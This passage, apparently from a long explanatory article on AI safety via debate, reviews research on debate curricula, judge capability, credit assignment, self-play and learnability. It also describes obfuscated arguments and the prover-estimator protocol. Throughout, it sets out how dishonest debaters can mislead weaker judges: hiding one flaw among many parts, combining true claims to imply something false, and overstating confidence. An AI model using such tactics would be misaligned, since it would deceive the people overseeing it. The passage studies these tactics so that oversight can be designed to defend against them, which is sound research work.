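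Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading assistant than to an opponent. This objection still stands, because the experiment shows that a judge can use an honest attempt at criticism, but not that the judge could cope with a critic trained to win.

Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect on the three code and logic pairings where debate helped. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique was enough for labelling existing answers, which is encouraging for a curriculum that starts with two turns. But a critic in training may behave differently if no one replies to it, because it is then penalised less for false objections. Elasky and colleagues say their experiment could not detect such effects.

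### Why some judges gained nothing

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two code pairings where debate did not help, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The debaters in all five code and logic pairings were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this alone was not enough for debate to help.

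The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves. In the pairings where debate helped, they had done so in 78% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge's rate was 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges summarised the critique as if it were testimony instead of testing it.

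In the five code and logic pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone would be enough.

The judge's ability to solve the problems was a poor predictor of whether debate would help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve few of the logic puzzles alone, but it scored 14 points higher with debate than with consultancy. The gpt-oss judge could solve 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing from debate. The tasks and model families differ, but the contrast suggests that a designer should test how well the judge labels answers with and without a critique, as well as whether it can find the answer. Training doesn't have to begin with questions the judge cannot answer, and choosing such questions doesn't guarantee that debate will help.

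Elasky and colleagues describe a capability floor for judges, which depends on the subject. Judges below it summarise arguments rather than check them, and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to check. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people may have less trouble using a debate than weak models do.

Even a judge above the floor can rely too heavily on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's view without checking it, an approach that works while the critic is honest and usually right.

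### When the judge is too strong

Elasky and colleagues also had Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, rejudge the programming debates. The consultancy score rose from 69.2 to 80.5, while the debate score barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

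In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, the judge ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. The stronger judge gained so little because it was already close to that level. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that weakening the judge made extra turns more helpful, although a less accurate judge also slowed training.

The window should therefore move during training. If the critic improves and the judge doesn't, the critic can help on questions where it previously knew no more than the judge. Other questions will drop out once the proposer always answers them correctly. Elasky and colleagues had to abandon several datasets, including the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the programming tasks of HumanEval+, because their models had already mastered them.

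### Hiding a text from the judge

Before models could argue well, researchers often gave the debaters more information than the judge, as in the digit experiment of 2018. Later experiments did this by hiding a text from the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presents this as a stand-in for "sandwiching", which tests whether a method can raise a non-expert to an expert's level. Experimenters can score the result because they know the expert's answers.

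Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters. They assigned each debater one of two answers, only one of which was correct. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. The judge reported a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. The 19 debaters and judges included 12 members of New York University's debate team.

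The judges could not answer the questions on their own. In 91% of the debates, they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a consultancy, in which one person argued for an answer chosen at random. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds rather than 4.0.

Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence, often repeated itself and rarely engaged with its opponent's arguments. Skill also mattered in the human debates. In 46% of those that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence well. Questions the judge can't answer are of little use if the debaters can't argue about them well,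 which supports giving debaters some easier practice first.

The experiment shows that two opposing sides can lead a judge who knows nothing about a story to the right answer. But the debaters only had to know more than the judge, not reason better. Once a debater has quoted the decisive passage, the judge can understand it as well as the debater does. With a difficult proof, by contrast, the judge may read every line and still not see the mistake, even after a critic has pointed to it.

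Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to cases where the debaters reason better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate helped less when the judge could read the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than better checking. In the talk, Michael said researchers still lacked good positive results on tasks with no hidden text, such as graduate-level science questions. The 2026 results on code and logic partly fill that gap, because the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

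Texts hidden from the judge could still be useful in the first stage of a curriculum. A question about a story can be easy for debaters who have read it, impossible for a judge who hasn't, and settled by one quotation. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, but these might be ideal for beginners. Debaters would learn to find and present evidence, though they would still have to learn to explain an error in reasoning.

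### Does training on easy questions carry over?

A curriculum that begins with easy questions depends on easy-to-hard generalisation, where training on easy tasks improves performance on harder ones. Recent studies of this generalisation have trained or tested models on ordinary questions, not debates.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions. They used a formula from educational testing, in which the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty β is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 88% when ability is 2 units higher.

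They sorted each set into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, models sometimes did worse than they had before training. A model trained on the easiest tenth of one broad exam improved on neighbouring groups but did badly on the harder half.

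For debate, this favours small steps over a jump from very easy questions to very hard ones. The evidence is indirect, because Kordi and colleagues trained models to imitate correct answers and used only one difficulty level at a time. They leave open whether a curriculum ordered by difficulty would do better.

Earlier studies disagree. According to Kordi and colleagues, a 2024 study found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, while a 2025 study found that reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest examples. Another study found that models trained to score answers could carry their skill over to harder problems even when models trained to give answers did not. If that holds more widely, a critic's skill might carry over better than a proposer's, but nobody has shown this for debate.

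Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings had little relation to how difficult questions were for models. Even the number of reasoning steps, the measure closest to the depth of a debate, was unreliable. Its correlation with difficulty for models was 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Researchers designing a curriculum should therefore test its questions on the models they are training.

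A model trained on easy questions can also learn to track something other than correctness. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting correct answers out of a model when only easy questions have labels, or none do. One method trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to pick out correct solutions to school mathematics problems. When the experimenters added a note that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. No method was reliable across all their tests.

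Staged training could fail in a similar way, although Canavan and colleagues did not use debate or reinforcement learning. If the honest side also sounds more confident in easy debates, a judge in training may learn to reward confidence. The designer might not notice until later debates, when the more confident side is wrong, and might never notice on questions with no answer key.

A high reward in an early stage doesn't show that a model is ready for the next one. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Qwen mathematics model took 302 steps to reach its highest reward, and by then its score on a separate test had risen 29.7 points. A Llama model took only 55 steps, but its test score rose 10.8 points. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, a sign that it was memorising. Debaters that quickly start winning an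 easy stage may likewise have learned its particular questions, so the designer should test them on new ones.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this problem is worst for the questions that scalable oversight is meant for. To know whether training on easier tasks has worked, researchers must either evaluate the hard task or understand generalisation well enough to predict the result. The paper suggests that a model could train on easier tasks and debate could then check its work on hard ones, but this works only if debate is already reliable on the hard tasks. Until then, the paper proposes experiments with tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert cannot, and with finished research whose results the model has not seen.

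## Are short debates easier to learn, and does self-play make a schedule unnecessary?

A debater gets its only reward, the verdict, after the last turn. When a model loses a ten-turn debate, the verdict doesn't show whether its opening claim was false, a reply in the middle missed the point, or its opponent argued better. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which action earned a reward, gets harder as debates get longer. This is the main reason to expect short debates to be easier to learn.

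### One verdict for many turns

Common training algorithms do little to distinguish good turns from bad ones. In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web-research agents with an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If two attempts earn rewards of 0.8 and 0.3, every action in the better one gets a credit of +0.5 and every action in the worse one gets −0.5. If a debater lost a ten-turn debate because of one bad turn, this method would penalize the nine good turns as much as the bad one.

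Over many debates, good turns appear more often on the winning side, so these errors average out. How many debates this takes depends on how the turns combine. As a toy example, suppose that each of a side's turns is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the side wins if most of its turns are good. With three turns, a side wins 75% of the time when a given turn is good and 25% of the time when it is bad. With nine turns, the figures are 64% and 36%. The learner needs three or four times as many debates to detect the smaller difference, which is manageable.

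Lengthening debates hurts learning much more if a single mistake loses the debate, as it should when the judge's rule is that refuting one point is enough to win. Suppose, again as a toy example, that a side must get every move right and has a 30% chance of getting each one right. If a debate takes one move, at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds 99.7% of the time. If it takes five moves, a single attempt succeeds 0.24% of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds 3.8% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, all sixteen attempts fail and the model learns nothing.

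Now suppose that earlier training has raised the chance of getting each of the last four moves right to 0.95. The chance of getting all five right is then 0.3 × 0.95⁴, or about 0.24, and the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is about 99%. The new move is as hard as before, but training now almost always includes an attempt in which getting it right leads to success.

A designer should care whether a model practises the first or the last moves of a debate, even though the arithmetic is the same either way. In the prime-counting debate, a model can practise the last moves by debating ranges of two numbers, then four, then eight, and the judge can settle all of these debates. If the designer instead starts with the full range and stops after two splits, the model practises the opening moves, and the judge may have to guess who is right.

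Irving and colleagues considered two ways to make debate easier to learn without shortening it. One was to treat each step as a contest between a new pair of agents, with the judge picking a winner for every pair. Each statement would then have its own reward, but the judge would have to assess single statements in the middle of an argument, which may be much harder than judging a whole debate. The other was to let each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns. This should make strong play easier to learn, because a debater could easily detect an intentional lie, even if it still had to work out how to refute it.

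### Self-play as a natural curriculum

The toy calculation assumes an opponent that exploits every mistake, but in self-play the opponent is only as good as the learner. Irving and colleagues therefore say debate has a natural curriculum. If both sides start by arguing at random, the proposer at first only has to beat a random critic. As either side improves, the other has to improve to win. Self-play had already trained systems to a very high standard in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2, without anyone designing a sequence of easier games.

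This is a good reply to the worry that beginners would never win. Suppose the critic in the five-move example catches only 20% of wrong moves. A move is right 30% of the time, and wrong but missed by the critic 56% of the time, so it survives 86% of the time. The proposer then gets through all five moves in 47% of debates, which gives it plenty of wins to learn from.

Self-play can make up for a shortage of wins, but in long debates between beginners, most wins reward mistakes that nobody caught. In this example, only about one in 200 of the proposer's wins in the long debate contains no mistakes, compared with about 35% in a one-move debate against the same critic. Short debates therefore still have an advantage, though real moves are not independent in the way the example assumes.

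Self-play also adjusts only the strength of the opponent. The rules of Go determine when a game ends, but a designer has to decide how many turns a debate lasts and which questions to use. Even when two beginners are well matched, their debate can have too many or too few turns for the question, and self-play won't correct this.

Self-play doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because neither side is lying. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo used an opponent pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should settle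 on optimal play.

A staged curriculum could run into the same cycle. If proposers become honest during the two-turn stage, critics may reach the ten-turn stage with little recent practice against lies, and none against lies that take ten turns to expose. A designer could check for this by having the current critic debate proposers saved from earlier in training.

### Learning what an unknown judge will accept

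The complexity results from 2018 show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that most earlier theory leaves out this learning problem because it assumes debaters already know how the judge decides.

In the model, training is a series of rounds. In each round, the proposer answers a yes-or-no question, then both sides make a fixed number of arguments and see the judge's verdict. The debaters don't know which arguments the judge will accept, only a set of possible judges that includes the real one. For each possible judge, the true answer to a question is the one the proposer could defend against any reply.

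The measure of success is the number of mistakes, or rounds in which the proposer's answer is false. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the correct label after each prediction, but here nobody tells the debaters when they have made a mistake. Even if the judge applies its rule perfectly, a proposer can win with a false answer because the critic missed the right reply.

Lechner and colleagues first study debaters that cooperate, meaning the critic chooses its objections to help the pair find the truth rather than to win. For this case they define the debate learning dimension, which is the lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee, whatever questions come up. If the dimension is infinite, no deterministic strategy can keep the number of mistakes finite.

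### When opponents learn less than partners

One of their examples has a special question, whose answer may be yes or no, and an unlimited number of ordinary questions, whose answer is always no. On the special question, the judge ignores the arguments and gives the true answer. On each ordinary question, the proposer must choose between two arguments and cannot tell which one the critic can refute.

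Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they answer no to every ordinary question and learn the answer to the special question from the first verdict on it.

Lechner and colleagues assume that opposed debaters each try to minimise their worst-case regret, which for the proposer is the number of debates it loses. If every question is a new ordinary one, the proposer has to guess which argument is safe and loses half the time, and no strategy can guarantee a better result. A proposer that guesses at random on the special question, however often it comes up, also loses half the time, so it counts as optimal by this standard. If the special question comes up in every round, half of the proposer's answers are wrong, however long training lasts.

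Lechner and colleagues conclude that training opponents can be worse than training partners. The example shows only that opposed debaters can be optimal at winning without learning the truth. It doesn't show that competition prevents them from learning it, because a proposer that remembered the verdict on the special question would also meet the worst-case standard, and would stop making mistakes.

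Another of their examples shows how much depends on the critic. A question has two possible answers, and the proposer can make a strong argument or a weak one. With the strong argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic says, but with the weak one, the critic's reply decides the verdict. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it until it loses, and then tries another.

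If the critic always concedes, a proposer that starts with the false answer and the weak argument wins immediately and never changes. It starts this way a quarter of the time, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are false. If the critic refutes everything it can, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before finding the right combination.

Lechner and colleagues use this example to argue that a critic's objective should not count debates it could not have won. If critics are judged only by their worst-case losses, one that always concedes does as well as any other, because a perfect proposer would beat them all. Ordinary training gives critics a reason not to concede, since it rewards each win against their actual opponent. The example still suggests that proposers need a competent critic early, before they settle on arguments that win only because nobody challenges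 them. Short debates may help if critics learn to refute short arguments sooner than long ones.

### What wrong verdicts cost

The results so far assume that the judge applies its rule without error. Lechner and colleagues also study a judge that gives k wrong verdicts. They prove that for every number d there is a learning problem on which cooperating debaters need to make only d mistakes with a reliable judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes with this one.

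The proof uses a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is no and the judge always says no, or the answer is yes and exactly one argument will convince the judge. Each debater makes one argument per round, so with a reliable judge they can test all 4d arguments in 2d rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no while they search, they make d mistakes.

Now suppose that an adversary can turn k verdicts from yes to no. The judge then rejects the convincing argument the first k times the debaters try it, so they can't rule out any argument until they have tried it more than k times. Until then, their answer is no better than a guess. If d is 10 and k is 5, the proof gives an average of about 50 mistakes in the first 200 rounds, so changing 2.5% of the verdicts makes about a quarter of the answers wrong.

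In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus some smaller terms, so the learner's error rate eventually approaches the error rate of the labels. In debate it may never do so. A matching upper bound shows that a randomised strategy for cooperating debaters makes at most 16 × d × k mistakes on average.

Misleading arguments and judge errors can also together make the feedback useless. In another example, each question has four possible exchanges of arguments, one of which leads the judge to the wrong answer. If the debaters choose exchanges at random and go with the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge also gives the wrong verdict in a third of rounds, whatever the debaters argue, the chance of a correct verdict falls to two thirds of three quarters, or one half. The debaters then learn nothing,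 even though the judge applies its rule correctly in most rounds.

Lechner and colleagues don't discuss stages of training, so any conclusion about a curriculum is an inference. Debaters know least at the start about which arguments the judge accepts, and a wrong verdict can make them abandon a sound argument before they have tried it often enough. This is a reason to begin with questions the judge answers reliably once it has heard the arguments, and to collect several verdicts on the same argument. Starting with short debates doesn't by itself protect against wrong verdicts, because the bound already holds when each side makes one argument.

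None of their theorems compares debates of different lengths, and longer debates might be easier to learn from when one good argument is enough, because each extra turn is another chance to find it. If each side in the 4d example could make ten arguments instead of one, and the judge responded to any convincing argument among them, the debaters would need only a tenth as many rounds to test everything. Extra length makes learning harder, however, when every move has to be right.

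### Why an earlier theory was more optimistic

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, reached a more encouraging result by treating debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. They address the problem of having too many possible statements for a player to try one by one, since a response of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms.

Each player therefore gets an oracle, an imaginary helper that instantly finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. An opponent can exploit a player that always chooses the exact best response to the past, so the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing. This keeps the player's regret low, where regret is how much more the player would have earned by sticking to the best single response in hindsight. After T rounds, regret is on the order of √(T × n), which grows more slowly than T, so the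 average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players keep their regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

According to this formula, a response twice as long needs about twice as many rounds to reach the same average regret. Difficulty therefore grows far more slowly with length than in the five-move example, where each added move multiplies it. But the formula relies on an oracle for the hardest part, finding a good argument among 2ⁿ possibilities, and a language model early in training has no such oracle.

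Lechner and colleagues place Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan's *The hidden game problem* (2025) in the same group. As they describe it, in both papers the players can query an oracle for the payoffs, so they never have to learn how the judge decides, and the equilibrium answer is assumed to be correct. Low regret in this sense means that debaters play the game well, but training a debater also has to settle whether the game rewards true answers.

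### Lengthening tasks for other language models

Since 2025, several teams have tested gradual lengthening on language models that solve problems or use tools. These models had no opponent, but like debaters, they had to learn from one reward at the end of many steps.

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment similar to the five-move example. They chained school mathematics problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next problem, and rewarded the model only for the final answer. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters trained for 200 steps on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. Other models received the same amount of training without the stages.

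| Training | Chains of 2 | Chains of 5 | Chains of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Single problems only | 37.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Chains of 5 only | 43.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Random mix of lengths 1–5 | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Lengths 1–5 in stages | 58.5% | 9.8% | 3.2% |

Training only on the longest chains made the model worse at them than it was before training. The random mix contained the same lengths as the staged programme but did worst of all, so the order mattered as well as the content. The staged model also improved on chains of seven, which were not in its training data, but still failed 97% of them.

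Solving longer chains of problems required more than accuracy on single problems. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. If debate is similar, a model that argues well in a two-turn debate may still lose track of its own claims in a ten-turn debate.

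They also offer a theory of why stages help. How much a model can learn from a batch of attempts depends on the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of complete success. This chance shrinks exponentially as chains get longer, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially. If the model masters each length before moving on, the total grows only as a fixed power of the length. To solve chains of ten half the time, for example, it would need about 93% accuracy at each step before adding the next. Rewarding each correct step separately would reduce the number of attempts similarly. The theory assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, which is reasonable for chains because every long chain contains the shorter ones.

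Other teams varied the number of turns an agent could take. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that search agents with a fixed limit of ten turns improved quickly and then collapsed, while agents with a limit of five improved steadily and then stopped improving. Raising the limit in phases avoided both problems. On four sets of tasks, the staged agents scored a modest 2 to 4.5 percentage points higher than agents trained the same way without stages. On the web-navigation test WebArena, the staged agents scored 26% and the others 22%, a difference of two tasks out of 50.

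In *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), web agents limited to five steps learned quickly but soon got worse, and they stopped too early even when the test allowed more steps. Agents limited to twenty steps learned slowly. Their successful attempts often included pointless actions, such as going back or trying random links, and the agents at first treated these as part of the reason for success. Because of the same credit-assignment problem, a debater that wins after several turns of padding could learn to pad.

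The next table compares success rates, in percent, under fixed and rising limits. Shen and colleagues used limits of 10 and 30 steps. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used limits of 15 and 50 turns on AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, and BFCL, a test of calling software functions. Zhang and colleagues introduced the adaptive limit.

| Test | Fixed, short | Fixed, long | Steady rise | Rise in jumps | Adaptive |
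|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (Shen and colleagues) | 59.1 | 45.2 | – | 64.8 | – |
| WebArena (Shen and colleagues) | 23.8 | 19.0 | – | 26.1 | – |
| AppWorld, 7B model (Zhang and colleagues) | 21.5 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 39.5 |
| AppWorld, 14B model | 56.6 | 65.8 | 67.5 | 60.1 | 77.9 |
| BFCL, 7B model | 66.9 | 60.4 | 69.1 | 55.8 | 71.6 |
| BFCL, 14B model | 68.8 | 64.1 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 73.6 |

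A rising limit usually beat a fixed one, but the result depended on the schedule. On BFCL, the smaller model did worse with a limit that rose in jumps than with either fixed limit. In a small test by Shen and colleagues, however, the same kind of schedule had beaten a slower, steady one, 32.3% to 29.5%, so no single pace seems to be best.

The adaptive method of Zhang and colleagues sets the turn limit from the agent's recent successes. It finds the number of turns within which 90% of them finished, adds ten, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way towards the result. If 90% of successes took 20 turns or fewer and the limit is 15, the target is 30 and the next limit is 16.5. The limit can also fall. In runs that started from 10 and from 50 turns, it settled in the range where fixed limits worked best. On AppWorld, raising a fixed limit eventually stopped helping, and limits between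 30 and 60 turns gave about the same results.

Tang and colleagues provide weaker evidence on accuracy. Their agents kept improving as the limit on tool calls rose from 25 to 50 to 75, while a run with a limit of 75 from the start got worse. However, that run also kept a teacher model's guidance on throughout, and a run with the same guidance and a limit of 25 got worse too, so the long limit may not have caused the decline. The evidence on computing time is clearer. Collecting a batch took 14.8 minutes on average in the first stage and 25.3 minutes later, so starting short can save computing time even if it doesn't improve the final model.

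### Why debate may respond differently

A short turn limit can do more harm in debate than in agent tasks. An agent that runs out of turns fails its task and usually gets no reward, so it misses a lesson it can learn later. In a debate, the judge still picks a winner when the turns run out, so debaters may learn to rely on last-minute objections like the one about the passport.

Lengthening a debate also gives the critic more turns. An argument that reliably won in two turns may lose in four, so the proposer may have to unlearn some of what it learned in the earlier stage. A web agent doesn't have this problem when its limit rises from 10 steps to 20, because the websites stay the same and whatever worked in 10 steps still works.

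Most of the agents had more reliable feedback than a debater would. Motwani and colleagues checked final answers against a key, and Tang and colleagues scored their agents with a model that could see the correct answer. Shen and colleagues came closer to debate, because their reward came from a model that read the agent's actions and screenshots. That model agreed with WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time, so roughly one label in nine was wrong. Staged training still helped, which is mildly encouraging. But their agents mostly clicked and typed on web pages, whereas everything a debater writes is an attempt to persuade the judge, so a debater has many more ways to find the judge's weaknesses during training.

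Finally, a longer task usually gives an agent more practice at the shorter ones. A model that solves chains of five problems has to solve each single problem, and an agent that books a trip still has to click the right links. But in debate, a critic whose opponents have become honest gets no practice at exposing lies, however gradually the debates lengthen.

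## What must hold for a longer argument to remain trustworthy?

A critic well practiced at exposing lies can still fail in a deeper debate, because it may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. It can check every part of a short argument, but in a deep one it has to choose which part to pursue at every split, and a single bad choice leads the debate away from the flaw. Bob avoided this problem in the prime-counting debate because he could count the primes in any range, so he always knew which half was false. Real debaters have limited computing power and often can't check each half this way.

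### The physics debates at OpenAI

The problem showed up when Barnes and Christiano's team at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. *Debate update* describes these debates, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had to reason carefully but know less physics than the debaters, so the team accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

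Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop each one. Some debaters steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and objections, then continued the debate on one of them. A debater could also keep asking the same question so that the debate never reached anything the judge could check. Under the new rules, a debater lost a small part of its score for choosing where to continue. Debaters also made claims that were all true but together suggested something false, so the team let the other side dispute the inference as well as the claims.

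The team also had to change the scoring. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest debater's estimate is closer to the truth 98% of the time, so rewarding wins trains debaters to be overconfident. They switched to a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, and trained debaters to aim for the highest average score instead of the most wins.

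These changes worked well enough to expose a harder problem, for which the team had no fix.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into parts so that neither debater can find which part is wrong. Factoring gives a simple example. Suppose the proposer claims that 8,051 is prime. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, but doesn't identify what divides it. Any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which here is just under 90, so the proposer splits the claim in two: no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and no number from 46 to 89 does. The critic tries the possible divisors, finds 83, and disputes the second half.

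Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Both debaters can still run the test, and both know that one half of the argument must be false. But to tell which half is false, the critic would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and no one knows a fast way to find out. If the critic guesses, the proposer splits that half again, and the critic has to guess again.

The two debates have the same rules and the same type of argument, which is worrying for a staged curriculum. A critic trained on four-digit numbers would win reliably by trying every divisor, and would seem ready for longer numbers. But that method would stop working on them.

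The same trick works in ordinary logic. To defend a false claim F, a dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides think is as likely to be true as false. It then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend each claim the same way with a new statement, giving four parts, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 parts and still only one flaw. A critic that can only guess finds the flaw in half of one-level debates but in only one of every 1,024 ten-level debates.

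The judge can't solve this by distrusting any argument whose critic claims it has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking individual parts does little to distinguish the two, since almost every part of the flawed argument is also right. Barnes and Christiano also drew up honest arguments for two of the physics questions. With less than half of each written out, the arguments already had around 30 parts, and the largest disagreement over any final part was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

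They think a judge could learn to distrust the factoring argument, since everyone knows factoring is hard. They were more worried about the physics questions, because as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one for every question they studied. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and a handful of people arguing about physics may not behave like trained models.

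Barnes and Christiano conclude that a large argument deserves trust only if, were it wrong, random checks would probably find a flaw. This could hold if the argument is small relative to the available computing power, or if it is robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many parts fail. Later protocols build on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

The first approach is doubly-efficient debate, in which both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a simple version that works like the written-out prime count. The proposer writes out every step, and the judge checks only the one the critic disputes.

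If the full argument has T steps, the honest side needs computing time on the order of T × log T. For a thousand steps, this is about 10,000 units of work, and for a million steps, about 20 million. The judge needs the same number of human judgements however long the argument is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

Obfuscation fails here because a person must be able to check every step. An honest critic can check the steps one at a time, which takes about as much work as writing them. To defend the false claim about RSA-2048, the proposer would have to write out every trial division, which is impossible.

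Human judgement is rarely a clear yes or no, so debate also has a version for uncertain judges. Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clearly flawed methods. The model, acting as the proposer, excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

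The number of human judgements then grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in the judgements. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the conclusion's probability shifts by less than K points. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 100 independent steps are all correct. If each step goes from certain to 99% likely, the conclusion goes from certain to 37% likely, so K must be more than 63.

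A fixed number can also be large. With K equal to 1, the protocol as written has the judge collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers low in proofs of this kind. A practical version would need far fewer opinions, but nobody has shown how few.

If every claim splits in two, each extra level of depth in this protocol doubles the length of the argument and slightly more than doubles the honest side's work. Ten levels mean about a thousand steps, twenty about a million and forty about a trillion. The human effort doesn't grow as long as K stays the same. The protocol gives up the main attraction of the original idea, which is that the debaters explore one path and never write out the rest.

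Writing out the whole argument helps the judge, at least, by reducing how much they must read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a computation of a million steps arranged in 1,000 layers, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits if the debaters follow one path through the layers, but about 23 if one debater writes out all million steps and the other can find the error.

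### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

A critic that can't find a flaw in an argument may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds a protocol on this idea, with a prover as the proposer and an estimator as the critic.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
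2. The prover splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to fail together.
4. The prover picks one part where it thinks the estimator is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
5. They split that part in turn, until they reach one that a human can judge.

At each level, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities don't fit its previous one and the prover predicted the direction of the error. At the last level, the comparison is with the human's judgement. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

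This means the prover, rather than the critic, has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into nine parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a one-in-nine chance of being the false one, and rates the whole claim as certainly false. To benefit, the prover has to find a part where this estimate is badly wrong. But it has to guess, and eight times out of nine it picks a true part, where the estimator is off by only 11 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point.

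Software review works in a similar way. A reviewer who can't find a bug in a large program can still say that it probably has one. To get approval, the programmer then has to supply enough tests to make that doubt unreasonable.

### How much an argument can depend on one part

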